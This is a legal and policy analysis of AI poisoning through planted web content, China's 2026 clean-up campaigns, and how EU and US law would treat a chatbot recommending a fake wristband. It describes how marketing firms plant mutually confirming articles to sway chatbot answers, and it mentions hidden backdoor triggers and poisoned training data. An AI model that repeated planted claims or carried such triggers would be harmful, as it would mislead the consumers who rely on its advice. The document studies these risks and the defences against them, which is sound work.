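Fines and court cases were a small part of what Chinese authorities did about AI poisoning in 2026. State television exposed the trade, the security ministry warned the public, and the CAC ran a four-month clean-up that, by its own count, dealt with thousands of AI products. These campaigns created no new offence, but they made it harder for companies to claim ignorance and pushed AI providers towards checks that the written rules hardly mention.

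### Who runs them, and with what legal force

Every 15 March, World Consumer Rights Day, CCTV airs its annual consumer show, which Lv calls a name-and-shame show in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*. CCTV cannot fine anyone or order a website to delete an article. A regulator that wants to act on the show has to open a case and establish the facts separately.

CCTV also chooses whom to name. In 2026 it exposed the company behind the Liqing software but did not name the chatbots that had repeated the false claims.

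The CAC runs the "Qinglang" ("clear and bright") campaigns, which China Daily (2025) describes as an annual initiative for a cleaner internet, with priorities announced in advance. For a particular subject, the CAC gives its local offices a list of problems and a period in which to deal with them. These instructions to officials do not amend the Interim Measures or any other rule. Under Article 16 of the Administrative Penalty Law, documents ranking below departmental rules cannot create penalties, so officials can fine a company during a campaign only if it broke an existing rule.

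The Ministry of State Security, which handles counter-intelligence, publishes safety advice on its WeChat account. Its article of 21 April 2026, which 环球网 carried in a CCTV version, distinguishes planting false data from tampering with the model itself. In the second method, someone hides a trigger in the model, for instance through fine-tuning or a plug-in, and the model behaves normally until a certain keyword or type of product comes up. The ministry also warned, without giving examples, that hostile forces abroad could use GEO to spread political rumours and that polluted data could distort official statistics and decisions.

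The ministry urged AI operators to check where their material comes from and keep it traceable, and asked users to report suspicious recommendations. It cited the Interim Measures as existing law and set no new duty, deadline or penalty. Such warnings appear regularly. A June warning about tampered software packages, covered in GMT8Press' *Software "Supply Chain Poisoning" is gaining momentum* (2026), was better supported because a state monitoring centre had observed several recent attacks.

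A warning without legal force can still matter in a legal dispute, because several of the rules depend on what a company knew or should have known. After March 2026, an advertising agent can hardly claim not to know about planted reviews. The publicity matters less for clients. Liao Huaixue, a partner at the law firm Tahota, told the World Internet Conference that a brand's claim of ignorance carries limited weight with regulators. For a provider, the publicity helps to show that manipulation was foreseeable and that its safeguards should have covered it. But general awareness would not by itself start the provider's duty to remove illegal content, because the provider would not yet have discovered a particular false article.

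### What followed the March broadcast

Official and industry reactions came quickly:

- By 31 March, some major chatbots had introduced clearer labels for commercial content and adjusted their recommendation algorithms, according to the World Internet Conference, which did not name them.
- On 21 April, the Ministry of State Security published its warning.
- On 23 April, the national market regulator put GEO poisoning on its list of priorities for internet advertising. This comes from the trade newsletter 数据猿, which is not always reliable. It dates the CAC's campaign to February.
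- On 30 April, the CAC announced the campaign, as the official report, Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), confirms.
- On 21 May, market inspectors in Beijing visited the GEO firm Baifu.

The OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that the China Advertising Association and Xiaohongshu were starting work on standards and enforcement.

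The broadcast did not necessarily cause everything on this list. The evidence of a link is strongest for the security ministry's warning, which opens by referring to the recent exposure of the poisoning trade. The chatbots changed within about two weeks of the broadcast, so it may have prompted those changes too.

The case is weaker for the CAC's campaign, because the CAC would probably have run one anyway. China Daily (2025) reported that it held a three-month campaign against AI misuse in spring 2025, also in two phases. The list of targets then changed, and MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) describes data poisoning as one of the additions. The broadcast is a likely reason for adding it, but the launch notice does not mention the broadcast, and Chinese newspapers had been writing about invented products since February.

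The fines against Baifu and the Shenzhen firm should not be counted as results of the CAC's campaign without evidence that it led to those cases. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* reports that the CAC coordinated the campaign with the Ministry of Public Security and other agencies, but market regulators, not the CAC, imposed both fines. IT之家 reported the Shenzhen fine in October, after the four-month campaign had ended.

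### What the CAC meant by poisoning

The launch notice, translated in GMT8Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, lists seven problems for the first phase. The fourth is poisoning, a term the CAC uses for three different things. These include manipulation through altered training data, forged authoritative data or malicious GEO marketing. They also include teaching or advertising these methods, or selling tutorials and tools for them on shopping sites, which would cover a program like Liqing if its seller promoted it for planting falsehoods.

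In the CAC's view, a provider also contributes to the poisoning problem if its service does not check cited sources against one another, does not warn users of risks, or does not link to its references. The campaign thus told local offices to look for cross-checks that the three measures do not explicitly require. If a provider lacked them, the offices could press it to add them, but a formal penalty would still have to be based on something like the duty to take effective measures for accuracy.

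The other six problems in the first phase were unregistered models, weak filtering, unsafe training data, missing AI labels, illegal uses of AI, and poor management of open-source models. The second phase listed seven problems, including rumours, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to minors, but not poisoning.

### What the totals count

In its notice of 6 July 2026, the CAC reported that the first phase had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, removed over 6 million items of illegal or non-compliant information, acted against more than 26,000 accounts, and taken down over 1,300 AI goods and nine open datasets. Its second notice, of 2 September, gave further totals. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) and TechNode (2026) give figures for two earlier actions. TechNode covered a drive against unlabeled AI content.

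| Action | Items removed | Accounts | Products or sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI campaign 2025, first phase | Over 960,000 | Nearly 3,700 | Over 3,500 AI products |
| Unlabeled AI content, February 2026 | Over 543,000 | 13,421 | Not reported |
| AI campaign 2026, first phase | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 | Over 14,000 AI products |
| AI campaign 2026, second phase | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 | Over 2,400 websites and apps |

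羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) wrongly gives 5.61 million as the number of items removed in the whole campaign. The first phase alone removed more than that. If the two phases' counts do not overlap, the campaign removed about 11.6 million items.

None of these figures is specific to poisoning. The 14,000 products include websites, apps and AI agents, and many may only have lacked a filing. "Dealt with" could mean anything from a correction to a shutdown. The figure for AI goods is slightly more likely to reflect poisoning, because the launch notice mentions poisoning tools sold on shopping sites. But the notice also mentions services for removing AI labels, and the CAC did not give separate numbers for the two. The nine datasets could have contained planted text, or illegal content that nobody had planted.

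The first phase in 2026 removed about six times as many items as its 2025 predecessor and reached four times as many products. Abuse may have increased, but the list of targets had also grown, so the comparison is a poor measure of the problem. The figures measure how much work the authorities and platforms did, not how many users received a manipulated answer before or after the campaign. The CAC appears to have published no separate figure for poisoning since September.

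The case closest to GEO in the second phase involved a group of accounts promoting software that runs other accounts automatically, imitates real people and produces near-identical posts. A GEO firm could use the same software to fill a platform with reviews. The CAC classified the case under "internet water army", the usual Chinese term for paid commenters, and did not mention chatbots' answers.

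### Providers inspect themselves

The CAC cannot examine every chatbot, so the campaign passed much of the work to the companies. Under the launch notice, websites and platforms were to inspect themselves and correct any problems they found, supervised by local offices. Beijing's office combined self-inspection with routine patrols, technical screening and checks on tips. Zhejiang's was the most specific about poisoning. It listed poisoning, training data and the ability to review content as subjects for correction, and had companies improve how their systems judge meaning and run frequent regression tests, which check that a repaired fault has not come back. Jiangsu's opened a reporting channel that accepted complaints about poisoning. Guangdong's supervised companies on site and summoned them for talks.

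The CAC's July notice names five companies and what they did:

- Huawei added a check for generative AI filings and labels to its app store.
- Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its digital fingerprints, which recognize copies of known content.
- Zhipu built a model to review text, images and other media, with extra checks for conversations in which the user's intent changes midway.
- MiniMax blocked attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software.
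- DeepSeek put anomaly detection into its data collection and preparation, to stop malicious samples from influencing the model.

Only DeepSeek's measure directly concerns poisoning, but it covers training data, and the wristband articles arrived through web search. Alibaba's fingerprints might catch an exact copy of a known false article, but a GEO firm can have a chatbot rewrite the article in seconds. In the second phase, the CAC reported that Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie were strictly reviewing raw training material and limiting prohibited output. 羊城派 adds that officials had pressed these services to inspect themselves and to get better at recognizing content harmful to minors, which has little to do with GEO.

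During the second phase, the platforms published 46 notices about their own clean-up work. Neither of the CAC's notices includes test results for any of the companies' measures, so outsiders cannot tell what share of planted samples DeepSeek's detector catches.

These promises could still serve as evidence in a damages case of which safeguards are common in the industry, the standard that the Hangzhou court applied in the invented-campus case. A provider that announced a measure and never introduced it would have a particularly weak defense, because the announcement would show that it knew about the risk.

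### Whether the trade shrank

The best argument for campaigns is their speed. The CAC announced its campaign less than seven weeks after the broadcast, while the revised rules on internet information services were still a draft months later. Campaigns can also prompt fixes that are easy once someone insists on them. For example, He Yanzhe of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told the World Internet Conference that labeling commercial content is not technically difficult.

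Publicity may also teach people what the law already requires. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor who now advises on legal communications, told 北京青年报 that many people in the GEO trade do not think they are breaking the law. He attributes the small number of cases to local enforcement officers still learning to recognize this conduct, not to an unclear legal boundary. A television programme that shows the whole process, from fake article to chatbot answer, is instructive for both groups.

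Publicity also advertises the trade. In June, 北京青年报 found that the trade was better known and had new names for its services. Wang Dingtao told the newspaper that clients had become clearer since March about what they wanted. They wanted AI services to find them, mention them and describe them favourably, preferably for a long time.

One vendor described a real change in the same month. Ethan, the founder of Pallas AI, told DoNews that before the broadcast, dishonest competitors were posting 300 to 500 AI-written articles a day for a client who paid little more than 1,000 yuan a month. His own firm, which builds a database of facts about each client and has the client check the articles, could not compete on price. After March, DoNews reported, firms that mass-posted articles were declining and firms like his were growing. He has an interest in saying so, but his account is compatible with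 the newspaper's, since exposure can bring customers to both honest and dishonest firms.

Later evidence suggests that the GEO market grew. Nanfang Metropolis Daily counted 139 public tenders for GEO work in 2026 up to 27 November. There were fewer than ten a month from January to March, markedly more in April and over 20 in November. The buyers included carmakers, insurers and drug companies. Li Zhi of the research firm Analysys estimated the Chinese market at about 1.6 billion yuan in the first quarter, 1.9 billion in the second and 2.2 billion in the third.

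Neither series measures deception, since a carmaker that issues a public tender for GEO may only want accurate answers. The rise in April also doesn't prove that the broadcast created the demand. Market figures in this trade should be treated with caution anyway, because two other research firms forecast about 13.7 billion yuan and 94.2 billion yuan for 2026, which can hardly refer to the same market.

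The work has become harder, partly because of tighter supervision but more because of competition, according to Nanfang Metropolis Daily. More brands now want the same few places in an answer. People in the trade also told the newspaper that a leading AI platform changed its source rules in July, after which mass-produced, low-quality articles worked less well. As far as they can tell, the platform now uses at most 8% of any one article in an answer and checks a claim against at least three sources.

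This is close to what the CAC had asked for, and it happened in the same month that the CAC reported on the campaign's first phase. The campaign may well have prompted it. But the platform also had a commercial reason to act, since people stop using a chatbot that gives bad recommendations, and no one has established which mattered more. A three-source rule would not have stopped the wristband insider, who wrote 11 articles so that they would confirm one another.

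Whatever its cause, the change seems to have affected behaviour. An employee handling GEO for a consumer goods company in Guangzhou told the newspaper that posting too many articles at once is now risky, because the AI may treat them as poisoning and give the brand less weight. She worries about a lower position in the answers, which she can observe within weeks.

The reaction to the broadcast could also help publishers that already have official approval. 北京青年报 reports that academics and people in the news industry want the CAC to create a list of trusted sources for AI models to use first, similar to its existing list of approved news sources. Wang Sheng of People's Daily Online thinks the broadcast was good news for the media and that AI services should prefer its carefully edited material. A list would give lower priority to anonymous blogs, but also to honest small manufacturers and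 real customers. It might not keep out planted articles either. A GEO firm's employee told the same newspaper that the industry already pays to place articles on trade and local news sites because models give established media more weight.

### Accounts closed without published reasons

Under the Administrative Penalty Law, the regulator must explain the facts, reasons and legal basis for a formal penalty and listen to any defence before it decides. It must then put the decision in writing, and the person or company punished can apply for reconsideration or go to court. The account of the Baifu case cites the articles of law and describes the evidence, so outsiders can also judge whether the fine was sensible.

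The Qinglang notices offer much less detail. In its September notice, the CAC described seven types of violation and gave examples of each, but it masked the names of the accounts and products and cited no articles of law. For six of the types, it reported only that the accounts had been dealt with "in accordance with law and agreement". The agreement is presumably the platform's contract with its user. If a platform closes an account under that contract, no regulator has formally punished anyone, so the safeguards for administrative penalties don't apply. The user has to complain to the platform or sue it, even if the platform acted only under pressure from officials.

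Masking names is reasonable because a person who has had no hearing should not face national disgrace over one post. CCTV's show does not give the companies it names this protection. But masked names and missing reasons also make it impossible to check whether the authorities treat similar cases alike. If two bloggers post the same invented ranking of wristbands, one in June and the other in November, the first might lose his account during the campaign while the second faces no action, although the law had not changed.

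Time limits cause a similar problem for providers. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology told 北京青年报 that protection against poisoning is a continuous job, not a feature that a company launches once, but a four-month campaign rewards measures that a company can announce within four months. The CAC campaigned against AI misuse in two successive years, which could mean that the first campaign achieved little that lasted or that new abuses keep appearing, and the published totals are compatible with both explanations.

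陈 and 朱 would give priority to records. They want clients and GEO firms to keep logs of what they produced and where and when they placed it, and platforms and AI providers to record sources and how they handled illegal content, as far as each is able to. A regulator could use these records in November to check what a company promised in July. 陈 and 朱 also want a continuing process for false claims that keep returning to AI answers after the original is deleted. The CAC could improve its own reporting without a new law by publishing how many of the 14,000 products its offices acted against because of poisoning, and which rules those products had broken.

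## The same answer under EU law

Suppose the retired woman who bought the useless wristband lives in Munich. In December 2026 she asks a chatbot for advice. It searches the web, finds a dozen planted articles in German and recommends the Apollo-9, which she buys from an online shop for 80 euros.

The EU has no single set of rules for generated content like China's Interim Measures, and four laws matter most here. The AI Act regulates AI systems and models, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries such as platforms and search engines. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans deceptive marketing to consumers, and the Product Liability Directive sets out when a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product. The two Acts apply directly throughout the EU. The directives take effect through national laws, so parts of her case depend on German law.

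Several of these duties are so new that the date of the answer can change the result.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on hidden paid rankings and fake consumer reviews | 28 May 2022 |
| General DSA rules for search engines and platforms | 17 February 2024 |
| AI Act duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| AI Act transparency duties | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marking the output of services already on the market |
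| Extra DSA duties for ChatGPT | January 2027 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

### What the AI Act requires of the provider

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but not shopping advice. Article 15 requires providers to guard against attacks such as data poisoning, but only for high-risk systems, so it does not help the woman in Munich.

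The transparency duties in Article 50 do apply to an ordinary chatbot. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the amendments left the general start date for these duties at 2 August 2026. The provider must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text in a way software can detect. Like a Chinese AI label, the mark does not show whether the text is true.

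The developer of the underlying model must also keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of the most powerful models must, in addition, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attacks. None of these duties requires accurate shopping advice. The training summary would not cover the planted articles, because the chatbot found them through web search.

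Article 5, which prohibits certain uses of AI, looks more promising because it bans deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions. But the deception must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, and a loss of 80 euros hardly qualifies. The ban might apply if a provider deliberately steered heart patients towards a useless monitor. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the July amendments added two prohibitions from 2 December 2026, covering sexual images made without consent and child abuse material. Neither affects this case.

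The AI Act poses even less risk to the GEO firm. If the firm writes its articles with a chatbot, it is a "deployer" of that chatbot, but deployers have to disclose AI-generated text only when it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. A wristband review is unlikely to meet that condition. Even if it did, the firm would be exempt if a person had reviewed the text and someone took editorial responsibility for it.

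A false answer is therefore not unlawful under the AI Act merely because it is false. Someone who thinks a provider has broken the Act can complain to a supervisory authority but cannot claim damages under it.

### When the Digital Services Act covers a chatbot

The DSA defines an online search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million a month. The extra duties that come with the designation start in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Google Search has had the same status since 2023,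 and the service includes AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its results.

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it is still unclear how far the designation covers conversations without a search, but they see a case for treating the chat function as a related system that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment. This uncertainty matters little for the wristband, because the false claims came through search.

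Under Article 34, a very large service must assess the systemic risks of its design, including risks to consumer protection. The assessment must consider intentional manipulation of the service, such as inauthentic use, a requirement that fits GEO poisoning better than anything in the AI Act. The provider must then take reasonable measures against the risks it finds and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

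These duties concern the service as a whole. One false recommendation would not put OpenAI in breach, but ignoring evidence that content from planted pages regularly appears in its answers might. Such evidence should become easier to obtain, because Article 40 gives approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks and gives other researchers a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. Researchers could try to measure how often planted pages succeed, which CCTV's test did not do. A chatbot with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU has none of these extra duties.

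The blogging platform that carries the articles is in a different position because Article 6 protects hosting services from liability for what their users store, as long as they do not know that the content is illegal and remove it promptly once they do. The platform must also let anyone report illegal content. If the woman sends it the articles with proof that the Apollo-9 does not exist and it does nothing, it can no longer count on this protection.

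Article 6 is much harder to apply to the chatbot's answer, because the exemption covers information that a user of the service has provided. The woman provided a question, and the chatbot wrote the recommendation.

### German rulings on false AI statements

The Hamburg regional court was among the first to decide whether an AI's statement counts as its operator's own. In August 2025, the X account of xAI's chatbot Grok listed German organizations that supposedly depended on state money. One was Campact, a campaigning association, which denied receiving any. The court ordered the operator not to repeat the claim, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025).

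The court thought readers would take the statement as fact, especially since Grok described its own answers as based on facts. It held that the operator had adopted the statement by presenting it on its account, and that AI authorship made no difference. The order has limited weight as a precedent because the court addressed this point in only two sentences and the operator had offered no evidence that the claim was true.

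A Munich regional court gave much fuller reasons on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). When someone typed a publisher's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview then answered that the publisher was known for dubious practices and associated it with companies to which it had no connection. The overview cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

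Google argued that it was merely displaying other people's information and was liable only after being notified of an obvious violation. The court disagreed because the overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google could compare an overview with its sources, and people can search the internet without overviews. The court therefore treated the text as Google's own statement and denied Google the hosting exemption. It ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, and under German law such an order does not require fault.

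Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026) took nearly the opposite view in a case closer to the wristband case, since it concerned product recommendations. A perfume company objected that Google's AI answers named its brands and listed cheaper imitations. The Berlin court held that an attentive user recognizes such answers as a new format for search results, not as Google's own content. Their content depends on what others have published, and the company had not shown that Google favoured its advertisers. Google also earned nothing from the mentions, so any benefit to the imitators was at most a side effect.

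Part of the difference comes from the law involved. The Berlin court had to decide whether Google was using the trade marks in its own commercial communication, which is a narrower question than whether it is responsible for a false statement. The perfume company had also made clear that it was not accusing Google of ignoring a notice.

SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) reconciles the Berlin and Munich rulings by how far an answer departs from its sources. This has an odd result for poisoning, because the provider would be safer the more exactly its chatbot repeated the lie. If the chatbot faithfully repeats "quantum entanglement sensing" from a planted article, the provider can rely on the Berlin ruling, but if the chatbot adds an invented drop test, the Munich ruling applies.

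A less noticed part of the Munich judgment concerns complaints in the overview that may have come from anonymous customer reviews. The court still held Google responsible for them, because Google had reworded them and had not shown that it or its AI had checked them in any way. That reasoning fits planted reviews well, and a Chinese regulator might similarly ask whether a provider had screened its sources.

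Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) finds support for the Berlin approach in a voluntary EU code on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not treat providers as having authored every output. This argument is weak because a transparency code does not need to settle who is liable for a false statement. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* describes the German courts as converging on liability but does not mention the Berlin ruling.

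The disagreement may not last. The Hamburg, Munich and Berlin decisions all came from regional courts in interim proceedings, and Google announced in June that it planned to appeal the Munich ruling, as Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026) reports.

Even the Munich approach would do little for the woman with the useless wristband, because it protects people and companies from false statements about themselves. A rival wristband maker could use it against an answer based on planted smears, but the Apollo-9 answer only praises a product, so it damages nobody's reputation.

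### The client and the marketing firm

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is the strongest EU law against the people who planted the articles. It binds traders and anyone acting on a trader's behalf, so it covers both the client and the GEO firm, whether a chatbot or a person wrote the reviews. Article 6 prohibits misleading consumers about a product's existence or main characteristics, so advertising a wristband that does not exist is a clear breach.

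An annex to the directive lists practices that are always unfair, so nobody has to prove that they influenced a consumer's decision. Three of them are relevant:

- **Hidden advertising.** A trader may not pay for promotional editorial content in the media without making the payment clear. This applies even if every word is true.
- **Fake reviews.** A trader may not submit false consumer reviews or endorsements, or commission someone else to do so. The invented customer's review is plainly covered. The eight invented experts are covered if "endorsements" includes those by people who are not consumers, and Article 6 applies to them in any case.
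- **Paid rankings.** A trader that provides search results must clearly disclose advertisements and payments for a higher ranking.

The rule on paid rankings does not cover most GEO, because it concerns payments to whoever provides the search results. A GEO client pays a marketing firm, and the chatbot's provider receives nothing. The rule would apply if the wristband maker paid the provider directly, which is becoming more realistic. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe shortly before the designation, and that the company will have to publish a repository of those advertisements.

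As in China, a chatbot may read a properly marked advertisement and leave the mark out of its answer. No item on the list clearly covers this. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, want the answer itself to disclose any material influence from commercial content. That would help the user, but the provider would first have to recognize the influence, which GEO firms work hard to hide.

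The client may also have a chatbot on its own website. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* describes a cosmetic treatment company whose chatbot told visitors that the company's two directors, "Dr Rick" and "Dr Nick", were medical specialists, when they were doctors without specialist qualifications. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organization, sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the answers were the company's own misleading conduct. The company argued that the AI worked largely autonomously, but the court pointed out that the company could have given the chatbot instructions or filtered its answers. Vetrugno reports that the court gave permission to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

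If the wristband maker's own chatbot praised the Apollo-9, the Hamm reasoning would apply to the maker directly. It applies less easily to a general chatbot that recommends someone else's product without payment, because the Berlin court did not regard such mentions as a commercial act.

### What the buyer can recover

The woman's best claim is against the shop. Because she bought the band online, she can normally withdraw from the contract within 14 days without giving a reason. After that, EU sales law makes the shop responsible for goods that do not match the contract, even if it was not at fault. The manufacturer's public advertising counts towards what she could expect from the band, unless the shop can show, for example, that it could not reasonably have known about the advertising. German law also lets consumers claim damages from a trader who intentionally or carelessly misled them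 into a purchase. If the shop has disappeared, she could use this law against the client and perhaps the GEO firm, provided she can find them.

The revised Product Liability Directive seems to allow a claim against the chatbot's provider. It expressly treats software as a product, even when users only reach it through the cloud, and the claimant does not have to prove fault. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose evidence. If the provider refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or its causal role was likely. These rules would solve much of the proof problem that users face in a Chinese fault case.

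But the directive compensates only for death and injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. It excludes damage to the defective product itself and purely economic loss. The woman's only loss was 80 euros, which is purely economic, so she gets no compensation under the directive, however bad the chatbot's answer was.

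Suppose instead that she trusts the band's invented heart readings, ignores chest pain and suffers a heart attack, an injury the directive covers. Her claim against the band's manufacturer or importer would be fairly strong, but to succeed against the chatbot's provider she would have to show that the false answer was a defect in the software. According to the directive's recitals, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice held under the old directive that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when it should have said minutes.

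A chatbot's provider would rely on that ruling. The injured woman could reply that a newspaper's paper and ink still work when a column gives bad advice, whereas a chatbot's purpose is to produce answers. No court has settled this question under the new directive.

She would also have to check when the chatbot was placed on the market. The 1985 directive, which does not mention software, still governs products placed on the market before 9 December 2026. A provider that substantially modifies its chatbot after that date may bring it under the new rules, but it's not obvious which of its frequent updates would count as substantial.

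The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 covered claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, required courts to presume that a provider's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so that October. The withdrawal made little difference to the wristband buyer, because national law would still have determined which harms are compensated. German tort law generally does not cover purely economic loss caused by carelessness, and under the Civil Code, giving advice does not by itself create liability for the results. French law is more open to such claims, so a buyer in France might do better than one in Germany.

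### Compared with China

Chinese law gives the provider a continuing duty to make its answers more accurate, as well as a producer's responsibility for their content. EU law has no such general duty for an ordinary chatbot. It requires the provider to disclose its use of AI and, if the service is very large, to manage systemic risks. The people selling and promoting the wristband are the ones who must tell the truth about it. The two systems differ less in practice, because under both the easiest case is against the client and the GEO firm over the articles they published.

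A Chinese buyer generally has to prove that the provider was careless, while someone injured by a defective AI service in the EU may have a claim without proving fault. German courts can also order an operator to stop a false statement regardless of fault. But a buyer who has lost only the price of a wristband has a weak claim against the provider in both China and Germany.

The two systems differ most in how the state intervenes. Chinese authorities require filings for public chatbots, run clean-up campaigns and inspect GEO firms. The European Commission supervises the largest services through risk assessments and audits, while private claimants do much of the work of challenging individual false statements. A publisher, a perfume company, a campaigning association and a consumer organization brought the four German cases, and no regulator was a party to any of them.

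This is a weakness when nobody has a strong reason to sue. The woman is unlikely to go to court over 80 euros, and rivals may never learn that a chatbot recommended the Apollo-9 instead of their bands. Unless a consumer organization or an authority takes an interest, the campaign could continue, whereas a Chinese market inspector could open a case based on the articles alone. On the other hand, Google received a judgment that addressed each of its arguments and that it could appeal, while the owners of most accounts closed during the CAC's campaign did not.

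## The same answer under US law

If the woman lived in California and paid 90 dollars for the Apollo-9, the strongest case would again be against the people who sold and promoted it. Rival companies and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can use ordinary advertising law against the client and the GEO firm. Section 230, a 1996 statute, largely protects websites that carry other people's posts. The law is unsettled on whether it also protects a chatbot that rewrites those posts.

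### The client and the marketing firm

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive commercial practices. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and would matter to their choice, even if nobody loses money. Advertisers must also have evidence for a factual claim before they publish it. The FTC would therefore only need to show that nobody had tested "quantum entanglement sensing" when the articles went online, not that it fails.

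A GEO firm might argue that it wrote the articles for machines and that no consumer read them. That defence is weak for a public blog post, which anyone can open. It is slightly stronger for text hidden from human readers, because the FTC would have to argue that the firm deceived consumers through the chatbot's answer.

Section 5's monetary remedies are limited. For a first offence, the FTC can order a company to stop but cannot obtain a civil penalty. After an administrative order, it can go to court to seek refunds for consumers if the conduct was plainly dishonest, as inventing a product would be.

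The FTC's rule on fake reviews, in force since 21 October 2024, allows penalties for a first offence. It forbids businesses to write or sell testimonials from customers who do not exist or never used the product, so it covers the GEO firm directly. The client also breaks the rule if it spreads such a testimonial about its own product and knew or should have known that the testimonial was fake. The invented user's review of the Apollo-9 is clearly such a testimonial, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. It is less certain that the rule covers the eight invented experts, because it concerns consumers and celebrities, but Section 5 would cover them. The two rankings would break a separate ban if they appeared on a supposedly independent review site that the client controlled.

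The maximum penalty, set in January 2025, is $53,088 per violation, and the FTC normally adjusts it for inflation every year. If a court counted each of fifty fake testimonials as a violation, the maximum would be $2,654,400. The penalty applies only if the company knew, or the circumstances imply that it knew, that the rule prohibited its conduct. The court must also consider the company's culpability, record and ability to pay, so a small GEO firm would probably pay much less.

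The FTC's endorsement guides explain how Section 5 applies to paid endorsements. Endorsements must be honest, anyone presented as an expert must have the relevant expertise, and the advertiser must clearly disclose any payment that readers would not expect. Since 2023 the guides have named public relations firms, review brokers and reputation management companies among those who may be liable. The guides are not binding, so ignoring them carries no penalty unless the conduct also breaks Section 5 or a binding rule.

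Under US law, responsibility can extend to intermediaries. LeadClick ran a network of marketers who promoted weight-loss products through fake news sites with invented reporters and customer comments. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), a federal appeals court held the company liable because it knew of the deception, could control the marketers and took part in their work. A media intermediary that edits fake wristband reviews and chooses where they appear would be in a similar position.

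The seller of a program like Liqing faces less legal risk in the US than it did in 2024. That year the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving subscribers the means to produce false reviews, and issued an order barring it from offering a review-writing tool. The agency set the order aside in December 2025, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation. A Hangzhou court, by contrast, had made two companies pay for offering such tools. The FTC's decision to set aside the order does not protect anyone who publishes the fake reviews.

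### Lawsuits by rivals and buyers

A rival wristband maker can sue over false or misleading advertising under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, without waiting for the FTC. The section covers claims about the advertiser's own goods as well as someone else's. The rival must show that the advertising claim would influence buyers and that it caused, or is likely to cause, commercial harm. If the claim is literally false, courts generally presume that it deceived people.

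The rival can ask for an injunction, its own losses and the defendant's profits, and a court may increase the damages to as much as three times the actual loss. Proving the loss is as hard as in China, but getting an injunction against the articles requires much less calculation.

Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act. They also cannot sue under the Lanham Act, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014). The woman would have to use state law. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act lets a buyer claim damages when a seller misrepresents what a product can do. For 90 dollars, seeking a refund or disputing the card payment makes more sense than suing alone, though many buyers could bring a class action.

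### What Section 230 protects

The blogging platform is in a far better position than the client. Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a service that merely lets people communicate as the textbook case for this protection. The platform would normally remain protected even if the woman sent it proof that the Apollo-9 was fake and it did nothing, whereas an EU host can lose its exemption once it knows about the fake.

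Section 230 does not protect a service for content that the service itself provides. The statute defines a provider of content as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. A platform that wrote a fake review could not use Section 230 as a defense, and the GEO firm and the client cannot use it for their own articles.

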